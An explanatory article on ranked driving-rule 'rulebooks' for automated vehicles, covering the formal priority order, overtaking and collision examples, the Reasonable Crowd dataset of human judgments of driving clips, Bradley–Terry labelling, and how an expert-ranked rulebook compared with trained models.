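# Learning the priorities of driving rules from human judgments of driving clips

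## How a rulebook ranks driving rules

A rulebook is a set of driving rules for an automated vehicle, ranked by importance. The ranking determines which rule the vehicle should break when it cannot follow them all. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed the idea in the 2010s. Researchers have since compared such rankings with the opinions of ordinary people, who watch two clips of a car handling the same traffic situation and choose the one in which the car drove more reasonably.

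Driving rules conflict every day. *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, a page by nuTonomy's parent company, Aptiv, gives the example of a double-parked truck that leaves no way forward except across solid lane markings. The car can either wait until the truck leaves or break a rule by driving around it. Aptiv holds that an automated car should do what a safe human driver would do. This standard is sensible but incomplete, because safe drivers differ and nobody has written down what they would do in every such case.

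Somebody therefore has to decide which rule gives way. Engineers or a regulator could decide, and so could the public, if researchers can collect people's judgments of driving clips and turn them into a ranking. Whether clip judgments are suitable for this depends on what exactly a ranking commits a car to, and early descriptions of nuTonomy's system were vague about that. IEEE Spectrum's *After Mastering Singapore's Streets*, from January 2017, describes a hierarchy with "don't hit pedestrians" at the top, followed by other vehicles and then objects. Rules about maintaining speed and staying on one's own side of the centerline rank lower, and passenger comfort lower still. When an idling car partly blocks the lane, nuTonomy's car crosses the centerline to keep up its speed. But the article puts the speed and centerline rules on the same level, so the hierarchy as reported does not explain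 why the car favors speed.

### Rules as violation scores

Two years later, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy gave the hierarchy a mathematical form in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They compare trajectories, which the paper calls "realizations". A trajectory is one way the ego vehicle (the automated vehicle under judgment) passes through a traffic scenario, including the movements of everyone else on the road. It contains only what an outside observer could measure, so the software's internal workings don't affect the comparison. The formalism doesn't rule out any trajectory, because sometimes every available outcome is terrible and the vehicle must still take one of them.

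In a rulebook, a rule is a function r that gives each trajectory x a violation score r(x) of zero or more. Zero means the trajectory follows the rule, and a larger score means a worse violation.

A rulebook matters most when a rule has to be broken, so Censi and colleagues discuss how to score violations. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the crudest score is 0 if the car never exceeds the limit and 1 if it does. Once a car has exceeded the limit for one second, staying over it doesn't make this score any worse. A better score counts the time the car spends above the limit, and multiplying that time by how far the top speed exceeded 45 km/h is better still. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A planner that minimizes this score avoids the collision if it can and otherwise brakes as hard as possible.

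A rule can be a law, but it can also cover comfort, progress toward the destination or local habit, as long as someone can write a score for it or derive one from data. The same list can therefore include both a legal duty and a passenger's wish for a smooth ride, and the priority order has to rank them differently.

### The priority order and what it implies

Formally, a rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, which is a relation "ranks at least as high as" that meets two conditions. Every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if rule A ranks at least as high as rule B, and B ranks at least as high as rule C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A preorder can leave some pairs of rules unranked.

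Two rules in a rulebook can be related in three ways, which *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) illustrates with examples from driving. One rule may strictly outrank the other, as avoiding a collision outranks using turn signals correctly. They may have equal rank, as with keeping to the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane. Or they may be incomparable, meaning that the rulebook does not rank them against each other, as with the safety of property and the safety of animals.

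The order on rules then produces an order on trajectories. Take two trajectories x and y through the same scenario. Trajectory x is at least as good as y, written x ≲ y, if every rule that x breaks worse than y does has some higher-ranking rule above it that y breaks worse than x does. In symbols:

x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

For x ≲ y to hold, every rule on which x does worse than y must be outranked by a rule on which x does better. If x ≲ y holds and y ≲ x does not, x is strictly better. If both hold, the two are equivalent, and Censi and colleagues show that this happens only when x and y have the same score on every rule. If neither holds, the trajectories are incomparable.

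Rules of equal rank and incomparable rules give the same result in this test, since following one rule in a pair cannot justify breaking the other. An engineer may combine two rules of equal rank into one score, such as a weighted sum, but incomparable rules stay separate until someone ranks them.

Censi and colleagues prove that the definition never produces a circle in which x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is better than x. Such a circle would leave a planner with no best trajectory among the three. Suppose x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as z, and x breaks some rule r worse than z does. Among r and the rules above it, take a highest rule s on which the three trajectories do not all tie, which exists because the rulebook is finite. On s, x cannot do worse than y, because the definition would then require x to do better than y on some rule above s, where all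 three tie. For the same reason, y cannot do worse than z on s. Since the three do not all tie on s, x does better than z there. This means s is not r, where x does worse than z, so s must rank above r. Every rule on which x does worse than z therefore has a higher rule on which x does better, so x is at least as good as z, and z cannot be better than x.

When the order ranks every rule strictly above or below every other, the comparison is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. The planner compares the two trajectories on the most important rule first and chooses the one with the lower score. It moves to the next rule only if they tie.

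Many planners use a weighted sum instead, and Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, an article about a 2026 journal paper by three of the nuTonomy researchers, explains their objections to it. With weights, a large enough saving in time can always outweigh a small loss of safety, and because the goals are combined into a single number, nobody can inspect that trade-off afterwards. Dividing the goals into hard and soft constraints has a different fault. If a pedestrian steps out and no action satisfies the hard constraint, the method can only report that the problem has no solution, although the car is still moving. A rulebook still ranks the available actions in that situation, even though all of them are bad.

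A fully ranked rulebook is rigid because the smallest difference on a high rule outweighs any difference, however large, on all the rules below it. Lower rules matter only when two trajectories tie on the higher ones, and with continuous scores, ties mostly occur when both trajectories score zero. Newer work, including *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), reduces this rigidity by treating all risks below a set threshold as equal.

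### Four ways past an obstacle

A small example in the 2019 paper shows how much a single pair of rules can affect the choice of trajectory. The ego vehicle meets an obstacle in its lane and can take one of four trajectories, a to d. Four rules each give a trajectory a score. Blockage (β) is 1 if an obstacle blocks the trajectory. Lane keeping (λ) is 1 if the trajectory crosses the lane boundary. Clearance (κ) is 1 if the trajectory comes closer to an obstacle than a threshold distance C₀. Path length (α) is the length of the trajectory. In practice the first three scores would also be continuous, but Censi and colleagues use zeros and ones to keep the example readable.

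| Trajectory | Blockage (β) | Lane keeping (λ) | Clearance (κ) | Path length (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: the obstacle stops it | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer than a |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer than b |
| d: crosses the boundary by a longer route | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Suppose first that the rulebook puts blockage at the top and path length at the bottom, with lane keeping and clearance in between and incomparable. Trajectory b is strictly better than a because it does worse only on path length and does better on blockage, which ranks higher. Trajectories c and d also beat a. They break the lane-keeping rule, which a keeps, but they do better on blockage, which outranks lane keeping too. Trajectories c and d tie on the upper three rules, so c is better because its path is shorter.

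The rulebook leaves trajectories b and c incomparable. Trajectory b does worse on clearance, and c does worse on lane keeping. Doing better on a higher-ranked rule would make up for either, but the only rule above each is blockage, on which the two tie. The shorter path of b does not help, because path length ranks below both clearance and lane keeping. Trajectories b and d are likewise incomparable. The resulting partial order ranks c above d and every other trajectory above a, with b incomparable to c and d.

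Censi and colleagues see the gap as an advantage, since a specification should leave open what its writers do not care about. A car on the road still has to act, however, and the gap can be closed by ranking either lane keeping or clearance above the other. The four rules and their scores stay the same, but the choice changes which option wins. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past inside its lane. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the line to leave more room.

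The team also ran both versions in its planning software for a Renault Zoe, nuTonomy's test car, with a stationary vehicle to overtake. Here the clearance score was continuous, given by κ(x) = max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the smallest sideways distance between the trajectory and the stationary vehicle. As in the example, the planned path kept the whole car inside the lane and came too close to the stationary vehicle when lane keeping came first, while it crossed the lane boundary when clearance came first.

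Under this formula, as long as the gap is smaller than C₀, each further centimeter of room justifies any amount of driving over the line. Once the gap reaches C₀, the clearance score is zero and more room doesn't improve it. The threshold therefore affects how the car drives nearly as much as the ranking does, and anyone who infers a ranking from people's preferences also has to choose a threshold.

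### Ranking collisions by fault

The overtaking case concerns manners as much as safety, but the paper also covers collisions, which are more serious. In the simplest version, an obstacle appears when the car is going too fast to stop, and the alternative to hitting it is to swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves, a choice few people would dispute.

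If there is also an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, both options end in a collision. To test this, the nuTonomy team gave the planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving toward the ego vehicle at 1 m/s. The ego vehicle was traveling at 9.5 m/s, and the team limited its braking to 3.5 m/s². A car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, here 9.5² / (2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 m, so it could not stop in time even if the vehicles ahead stood still. Because they were approaching, braking at that limit from the first instant would still leave the car moving at roughly 4 m/s when it hit the vehicle in its own lane.

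The violation score was the ego vehicle's expected impact speed under maximum braking. With a single rule covering all collisions, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane. The swerving path was longer, so the car had more distance to slow down and hit at a lower speed.

The team then split the rule in two, ranking a rule against collisions for which the ego vehicle is at fault above a rule against collisions that a third party causes. In the same scene, the planner now stayed in its lane and struck the vehicle coming the wrong way. The new order led to a faster impact, but one for which the ego vehicle was not at fault. Censi and colleagues say that this arrangement "fully captures" the concept behind responsibility-sensitive safety, a 2017 formal model of safe driving that requires above all that an automated car not cause accidents.

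The ranking is more extreme than it looks in the experiment. Under lexicographic comparison, an at-fault collision at walking pace is worse than a third-party collision at any speed. A rule about harm to people, placed above both collision rules, would make the ranking somewhat more proportionate. The paper's sketch of a full hierarchy does put human safety at the top, but the experiment contained no such rule. The experiment also assumed that the planner can tell who would be at fault in a collision, which is a legal question and often contested. And it is far from obvious that people who watched clips of the two crashes would pick the faster one because the other driver was at fault. The 2019 paper shows that changing the ranking changes the behavior, but it contains no survey of people's judgments and no assessment of whether the ranking is right.

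### Filling the gaps without undoing earlier decisions

A rulebook with gaps can serve as a common base that different parties complete in different ways. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook with regional additions, such as which side of the road to drive on. This works only if the additions leave the base intact, and they identify three operations that do:

- Priority refinement ranks two rules that were incomparable, as in the choice between lane keeping and clearance.
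- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one. The combined score must rise whenever either of the original scores rises; a weighted sum with positive weights qualifies.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Each operation provably preserves every strict preference of the original rulebook. The only possible change is that the new rulebook ranks one trajectory above another where the original left them incomparable or tied.

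A rulebook can still use weights through aggregation, which merges rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In another experiment, the ego vehicle had to change lanes before an intersection while a stationary vehicle stood in the way. The team aggregated two rules, one penalizing lane changes too close to the intersection and the other penalizing sharp turns, and ranked the sum below the blockage rule. Changing the weight on turning changed the planned path. Engineers can therefore adjust the balance between smooth steering and an early lane change, but the blockage rule takes priority over both.

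Augmentation may add a new rule only at the bottom of the ranking, because a rule inserted higher up could overturn comparisons that the existing rules already settle. A regulator who forgets an important rule therefore cannot add it later at the right level and keep the guarantee that earlier comparisons won't change.

In the article from Iowa State University, Konstantin Slutsky, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, describes how the law and manufacturers are meant to share the job of ranking rules. The law might put avoiding harm to humans and property at the top and leave open whether staying in the lane matters more than staying away from the curb. Each manufacturer could then rank those two rules as it liked, provided both stayed below the legal priority. Manufacturers would still need grounds for choosing a ranking, and evidence about what people find reasonable is one candidate.

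### A variant without gaps

A group from Boston University and the automated-driving company Motional, including Emilio Frazzoli of the nuTonomy team, proposed a priority structure in which rules can no longer be incomparable. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) calls this structure TORQ, short for "Total ORder over eQuivalence classes". Each rule belongs to a class, rules in the same class have the same priority, and the classes are ranked from lowest to highest.

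The reason was practical, since their controller needs a definite next class to relax and a partial order does not always provide one. The controller first looks for a trajectory that follows every rule. If none exists, it relaxes the lowest class and tries again, then works through further combinations of classes so that the top class is relaxed last.

Xiao and colleagues compare two trajectories by the highest class in which each trajectory breaks a rule. The trajectory for which that class is lower is better. If the class is the same for both, the trajectory with the smaller maximum score in that class is better. In their example, collision avoidance is in the top class, lane keeping and the speed limit are in the middle class, and comfort is in the bottom class. Trajectory a involves a collision, so it ranks below b and c. Trajectories b and c both break rules in the middle class, and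 b ranks first because its maximum score is 0.35, compared with 0.4 for c.

In this original version, two trajectories count as equivalent if they have the same maximum score in their top violated class, even if their scores in lower classes differ. An extended paper from later that year, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), breaks such ties by comparing the lower classes in order, which makes the comparison lexicographic.

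TORQ is tidier than the 2019 rulebook, but the comparison between 0.35 and 0.4 only makes sense if a lane-keeping score and a speeding score mean the same thing on the same scale. Xiao and colleagues confine all scores to the range from 0 to 1, but a shared range doesn't make the scores comparable. Taking the maximum also ignores every score in a class except the highest. Suppose the higher rules are tied, and one trajectory has middle-class scores of 0.4 and 0.1 while another has 0.4 and 0.3. Under the 2019 definition, the trajectory with 0.1 is strictly better, whatever the comfort score. Under the extended TORQ rule, the maximums tie at 0.4, and the trajectory with 0.3 can win on comfort. The 2019 theorem doesn't allow the maximum as a combined score, because the maximum need not rise when one of the two scores does. TORQ can therefore disagree with the rulebook even when the rules, classes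 and scores are identical.

### What the designers left to data

The definition of a rulebook does not specify where the ranking comes from. Censi and colleagues give their views on this in a few scattered remarks, and the later work with driving clips developed from those remarks.

They thought the violation scores themselves might be learned from observed driving, through techniques such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's behavior what that person was trying to achieve. They called thresholds such as the minimum clearance C₀ "great candidates" for learning, since drivers in different places leave different gaps. In a single sentence after defining a rulebook, they added that some of the priorities could come from data too. But they set all the orders in their experiments by hand, and the paper contains no human judgments of driving. Xiao and colleagues also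 mentioned that empirical studies or learning from local data could turn a partial ranking into a complete one, but used a ranking of their own.

However, human safety stayed at the top of the hierarchy, in rules that people wrote explicitly, and learned rules belonged near the bottom. Censi and colleagues claim that this arrangement lets the car adapt to the local driving culture without ever compromising safety, even if somebody feeds it malicious data. For learned scores, the claim follows from the definition of the hierarchy. A lower rule matters only where the higher rules do not settle the choice, so a corrupted score near the bottom cannot cause an extra violation at the top. The claim is weaker for learned thresholds. Clearance from a parked car is partly a matter of custom, but a door may open or a child may step out from behind the car, so a threshold that is too small reduces safety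 however low the rule ranks. For learned priorities, the protection covers only pairs of rules whose order somebody has fixed in advance.

In the main version of their paper, Censi and colleagues fix only human safety, at the top of the hierarchy, and leave the rest open for discussion. In another version, hosted by Aptiv and apparently earlier, they also fix comfort and level of service in last place. Both versions leave the middle open, including the rules of the road. Censi and colleagues did not think engineers alone should settle that order. They thought priorities that concern safety and liability should come from national or even global regulation, after an informed public debate. A vote on video clips is far from a public debate, but it is one way to ask the public.

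nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, for cars that drove themselves within a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ordered groups. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, far too many to ask people about one at a time. A dozen groups make only 66 pairs, which is manageable, but comparing groups assumes that the rules in each one belong together.

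Not every pair of clips would help to rank the groups, either. In the obstacle example, a person's preference for trajectory b over trajectory a does not help to rank lane keeping against clearance, because b ranks above a under both full orders. A preference between b and c does help, because the two orders rank them differently. Real clips are usually harder to interpret. Two recordings of a car passing a parked van will usually differ in speed, smoothness and timing as well as in lane position, and a viewer who picks one does not say which difference decided the choice.

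## The Reasonable Crowd dataset

Researchers at Motional wanted to test a rulebook against people's opinions of driving. They found no public data for the purpose, so they collected their own. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, which contains 92 traffic scenarios, 576 trajectories through them, and 40,560 pairwise judgments. In each judgment, one person chose between two clips of the same scenario.

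The researchers used a simulator, where they could change the ego vehicle's trajectory and keep everything else the same. Recordings of human drivers are more realistic, but they contain few rare or dangerous situations, and they can't show the same moment of traffic twice with the car driving differently.

The team built some of the scenarios by hand. For more variety, they used a traffic simulator to generate many candidate scenarios and trajectories and picked from those, looking for situations in which driving rules conflict. A scenario has about six trajectories on average, but the number varies. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a driving benchmark that uses the data, includes an excerpt in which one scenario has eleven. Six trajectories make 15 possible pairs and eleven make 55. Across all scenarios, the team collected judgments on 1,682 pairs.

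Helou and colleagues warn that the trajectories do not represent safe automated driving. A dataset of only safe trajectories would have been less useful, because comparing two clips in which the car follows every rule does not show which rule matters more.

### The annotators and their question

The judgments came from 65 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each annotator needed more than 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rating of at least 97%, and more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. The team used a questionnaire to determine driving experience. Candidates also had to pass a test on pairs that were easy to compare.

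The test screens out people who click at random, but also anyone whose idea of reasonable driving differs from the researchers' on the easy pairs, so some of the agreement in the data comes from this selection. Whether the 65 people who passed represent the reasonable driver of traffic law is a separate question.

The average annotator made 624 judgments, and the average pair received about 24, although published examples range from 10 to 34. On average, then, roughly a third of the same small group judged each pair. Adding clips would have increased the number of judgments without broadening that group.

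The annotators had to pick the clip that showed more reasonable driving. "Reasonable" can cover safety, legality, courtesy and good sense, and each viewer decides how to weigh them. Later users of the data have not always kept to this wording. The ScenicRules benchmark's documentation, *Evaluation against Human Preferences*, describes the votes as choices of which trajectory is "safer or more 'reasonable'" and then treats the preferred trajectory as the safer one. But safe driving can be unreasonable. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian standing well back from the curb takes no risk, but many drivers would find the stop unreasonable.

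### How often the crowd was split

Helou and colleagues measure agreement on a pair by comparing the votes for each trajectory. If n₁ people prefer the first and n₂ the second, the agreement is

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂).

The value of a is 0 when the votes are even and 1 when they are unanimous. The majority's share of the vote is (1 + a)/2. In one published example, 10 of 14 annotators chose the same clip, so a is 6/14, or about 0.43, and the majority's share is 71%.

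| Agreement a | Majority share | Pairs | Percentage of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| above 0.8, up to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 45% |

On nearly half of the pairs, more than 90% of annotators agreed. On 651 pairs (39%), at least 20% of annotators disagreed with the majority, and on 180 of those the vote was close to even. Assuming the midpoint of each band is typical, about 17% of the votes on an average pair went against the majority. This is consistent with the paper's finding that the median annotator agreed with the crowd's final verdict on 84.1% of pairs, although that figure slightly overstates agreement because each annotator's own votes counted toward the verdict.

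These percentages describe the dataset, not driving in general, because the team deliberately included pairs of varying difficulty. The bands are also rough. If drivers at large were evenly split on a pair, 24 randomly chosen voters would put it in the lowest band only about 69% of the time. The rest of the time, the pair would look more settled than it is. Careless clicks make pairs that nearly everyone agrees on look less settled than they are.

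### From judgments to crowd labels

To score a rulebook, Helou and colleagues needed a single verdict on each pair, the crowd label. They used the Bradley–Terry model rather than a majority vote, the simplest method, because the model also takes into account how the two trajectories did against others in the same scenario. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022).

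The model gives each trajectory i a positive strength pᵢ. The probability that a viewer prefers trajectory i to trajectory j is

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Each pair's label then goes to the trajectory with the greater strength.

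Suppose a scenario has three trajectories, A, B and C, and 30 people judge each pair. A beats B by 20 votes to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and A beats C by 24 to 6. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce these vote shares exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two-thirds and 4/(4 + 1) is four-fifths. The crowd labels are A over B, B over C, and A over C.

Real votes rarely fit so neatly. In general, the best strengths are those for which each trajectory's total number of votes, Wᵢ, equals the total that the model predicts:

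Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of people who judged the pair. Zermelo's method starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces each pᵢ with Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]. In the example, the totals are 44, 30 and 16. If all strengths start at 1, the first round gives 1.47, 1 and 0.53, and further rounds bring the ratios closer to 4 : 2 : 1.

The votes on individual pairs do not appear in this equation, only the totals. Very different votes can therefore lead to the same labels, as a second set of votes on the same three trajectories shows:

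| Pair | First set of votes | Second set of votes | Model's prediction for both | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20–10 | 14–16 | 20–10 | A |
| B against C | 20–10 | 14–16 | 20–10 | B |
| A against C | 24–6 | 30–0 | 24–6 | A |

In the second set, the majorities form a circle, with B beating A, A beating C, and C beating B. The totals are still 44, 30 and 16, so the model gives the same strengths and labels, and two of the three labels go against the majority. A crowd label therefore does not always match the majority vote for its pair. A mismatch is most likely where the vote was close.

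The Bradley–Terry model is useful for testing rulebooks because it removes circular rankings before the test begins. Censi and colleagues proved that a rulebook never ranks trajectories in a circle, so no rulebook could match all three majorities in the second set.

Unanimous votes can prevent the fit from converging. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a condition for a unique solution, apart from scale: the comparisons must be strongly connected. This means that a chain of comparisons leads from any trajectory to every other, with each trajectory in the chain having won at least one vote against the next. If every viewer preferred A to both B and C, no chain would lead from B or C to A, and the fit would keep improving as A's strength grew without limit. A would still clearly come first, but the software would need some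 way to stop.

### What a single label hides

The fitted strengths still show whether a preference is strong or weak, but Helou and colleagues lose that information when they reduce each pair to a label of +1 or −1. A 55% majority and a 95% majority get the same label, so a model that picks the wrong trajectory loses as much accuracy on one as on the other. The team partly compensates by also reporting accuracy separately for each agreement band.

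Labels on close pairs are also less reliable. If 55% of drivers prefer A to B, a random group of 24 will give B more votes than A about 24% of the time. If 95% prefer A, this almost never happens. Helou and colleagues argue that noisy judgments had limited impact because the team combined them into labels. Their argument is convincing for careless clicks on clear pairs, but combining votes does not resolve a real disagreement about how to drive.

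A close vote may be useful evidence for a rulebook. Suppose viewers split 13 to 11 between a car that stays in its lane and a car that leaves more room. The split could be a reason to treat lane keeping and clearance as incomparable, whereas the label counts as evidence for ranking one above the other.

In research on other kinds of labels, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts such "hard" labels with soft labels, which record how opinion is distributed and have improved predictions in several settings. However, a model trained on every vote may still fail to reflect disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested this with reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Even after training on all the individual judgments, these models scored the two answers about as far apart in disputed pairs as in pairs on which people agreed.

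Disagreement is also hard to tell from error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, points out that a 2–1 split could come from one person misreading the post. A 14–10 split among 24 voters is harder to explain as error, so the Reasonable Crowd is better suited to studying disagreement than many datasets.

Researchers can still do so, because the released data include the vote counts. In the excerpt that Chang and colleagues show, eight people preferred one trajectory and two preferred the other. Helou and colleagues released the data on GitHub, and Chang and colleagues were still using them in 2026. The ScenicRules documentation explains how to run the evaluation on a local copy of the trajectory and vote files. The original clips were on a Motional server. The evaluation does not need them, so its use in 2026 does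 not show that people can still watch them.

### Limits for learning priorities

Helou and colleagues scored every trajectory on 14 rules. The ego vehicle broke about four rules per trajectory on average, and about 23 of the 576 trajectories (4%) broke none. The most common violations were driving too close to other vehicles and leaving the lane. Lane violations were common partly because the rule counts every crossing of a lane boundary, even a legal one. Collisions and driving too close to pedestrians were much rarer, though about 14% of pairs contain a collision.

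Fourteen rules make 91 pairs of rules, so an even spread would give about 18 pairs of clips for each. Instead, the dataset has more conflicts between vehicle clearance and lane keeping, the two rules that Censi and colleagues left unranked in their obstacle example. The data are useful for those rules but offer less evidence about the highest-priority rules, where mistakes are most serious.

One vote is not enough to tell which difference between two clips mattered, but many votes together can help because most violations in the dataset are uncorrelated. An exception is hitting a pedestrian, which usually also means having come too close to one, so the judgments are of little use for separating those two rules.

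The team used an old version of its 3D driving simulator, and the clips do not always show clearly whether the car hit something. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that this reduced the quality of the judgments. A viewer who misses a collision and chooses that clip for its smoother driving appears to prefer smoothness to avoiding a crash.

Speed and comfort are also hard to judge from a simulation. Chang and colleagues left progress and comfort out of their comparison with the crowd because of limitations in the dataset. If the speed limit ranks low in an order fitted to these judgments, that might be only because viewers could not see how fast the car was going.

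The other road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the ego vehicle, so no clip can show a driver braking because the ego vehicle cut in. Cutting in is unreasonable largely because it makes other drivers brake, so this limitation weakens the evidence about yielding in particular.

All the scenarios take place in sunny weather on two maps, an urban one with four-way intersections and a small suburban one. They contain no traffic lights, stop signs, reversing cars, bicycles or other personal mobility devices. The judgments therefore provide no evidence about where stopping at a red light should rank, and their evidence about vulnerable road users comes from pedestrians, not cyclists.

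For future datasets, Helou and colleagues recommend asking annotators to comment on each choice, because the comments could reveal which difference between the clips led to that choice. They also suggest active learning, in which an algorithm picks the pairs of clips whose answers would be most informative about the rules.

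## An expert rulebook tested against the crowd

In 2021, Helou and colleagues used the crowd labels to test a rulebook of 14 rules, which subject-matter experts had written and ranked without access to the dataset. The study therefore measures how well an order set by experts, rather than learned from people's choices, predicts those choices. The team wanted to see how such data could be used to assess and improve a rulebook, and did not present this one as the correct way to drive.

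### The experts' order

The table lists the rules from most to least important. A vulnerable road user is a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle.

| Rank | Rule | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid collisions with vulnerable road users | Any such collision; a harder impact scores worse |
| 2 | Avoid collisions with vehicles | Any such collision; a harder impact scores worse |
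| 3 | Stay in the drivable area | Leaving the road, for example onto a sidewalk |
| 4 | Keep clear of pedestrians off the road | Coming too close; the required distance grows with speed |
| 4 | Keep clear of pedestrians on the road | Coming too close; the required distance grows with speed |
| 5 | Acknowledge vulnerable road users | Not slowing down enough for someone in the car's path |
| 6 | Yield to vehicles | Making a vehicle with the right of way change course |
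| 7 | Drive on the correct side of the road | Driving against the direction of traffic |
| 8 | Keep clear of parked cars | Coming too close |
| 9 | Keep clear of vehicles on the right | Coming too close |
| 9 | Keep clear of vehicles on the left | Coming too close |
| 10 | Keep clear of vehicles in front | Coming too close |
| 10 | Keep to the speed limit | Exceeding it; more time and more speed score worse |
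| 11 | Stay in lane | Crossing a lane boundary, even legally |

Four pairs of rules are incomparable. The experts did not rank the two pedestrian clearances against each other, or clearance on the right against clearance on the left. They also did not rank clearance in front against the speed limit or lane keeping, although they ranked the speed limit above lane keeping.

This order settles most of the conflict between clearance and lane keeping that the 2019 rulebook paper left open in its obstacle example. If the next lane runs in the same direction, moving over to give a parked car enough room ranks above squeezing past it within the lane. If the next lane carries oncoming traffic, the ranking reverses, because moving over breaks the rule about driving on the correct side of the road, which outranks clearance from parked cars.

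### The models it competed with

For comparison, Helou and colleagues trained several statistical models on the crowd labels. For each pair of trajectories, a model takes the first trajectory's violation score minus the second's on each of the 14 rules and predicts which trajectory the crowd preferred.

Logistic regression multiplies each difference dᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

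P(first trajectory is more reasonable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + … + w₁₄d₁₄)).

The weights should be negative, because a worse violation of a rule should count against a trajectory. The team left out the constant term that such models usually have, so swapping the two clips always reverses the prediction.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one rule, such as whether the first trajectory's lane-keeping score exceeds the second's by more than a certain amount. A random forest builds many trees and takes a majority vote. The team counted logistic regression and single trees as interpretable, because a person can read the weights or follow the questions, but not random forests, because the answer may depend on many trees at once. They also tried support vector machines, a Bayesian network and a small neural network.

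The rulebook works with less information than most of these models, since it uses only the direction of each difference and not its size.

Testing a model on pairs it was trained on overstates its performance. Helou and colleagues therefore divided the data into five parts and used each part once as the test set, training on the other four. They further divided the training data into ten parts to choose settings such as the depth of a tree. They ran the whole procedure ten times.

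They also kept all the pairs from one scenario in the same part. Pairs within a scenario share trajectories, so a model trained on A against B and B against C would have an unfair advantage on A against C. Holding out whole scenarios tested the models on traffic situations that were not in their training data, though still on the same two maps.

### How often each matched the crowd

The rulebook ranked 1,564 of the 1,682 pairs and agreed with the crowd label on 78.9% of them. It could not rank the other 118. In most of those, the highest-priority rules broken were clearance on the left and clearance on the right, and in the rest neither trajectory broke any rule.

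To get a figure for all the pairs, the team trained a decision tree, at most four levels deep, to decide wherever the rulebook did not. The combination reached 78.4%. The tree added little, since tossing a coin for the 118 undecided pairs would have given about 77% overall.

The next table compares the combination with three of the trained models. The last five columns divide the pairs by the share of annotators who voted with the majority.

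| Model | Accuracy, all pairs | Annotators who beat it | 50–60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 61.4% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 75.7% | 82.7% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 70.5% | 54.3% | 65.3% | 70.6% | 80.8% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with tree | 78.4% | 75.8% | 57.4% | 66.2% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 76.5% | 56.5% | 65.1% | 72.2% | 75.4% | 86.4% |

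The overall accuracies have margins of error of 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, so the 0.7-point gap between logistic regression and the rulebook is too small to show which is more accurate. The random forest's lead of 3.9 points, or about 66 pairs, is more likely to be real. But all the pairs come from only 92 scenarios, and a few unusual scenarios could shift any of these figures. Notably, experts who never saw the data did about as well as the interpretable models trained on it. Chang and colleagues later reached 80.9% on the same data with a different set of rules, also ordered by hand.

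The ranking cannot account for all of the 78.9%. If one trajectory does at least as well as the other on every rule and better on at least one, it wins under every possible order. Helou and colleagues did not separate such pairs from those where the rules conflict, or test a shuffled order of the same 14 rules. Either step would have shown how much the experts' priorities contributed. Without them, the result supports the rules and their order together.

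### The limit set by disagreement

Helou and colleagues compare the models with the median annotator, who agreed with the crowd labels 84.1% of the time. Chang and colleagues cite the same figure when they attribute much of their own rulebook's shortfall to variation in human judgment.

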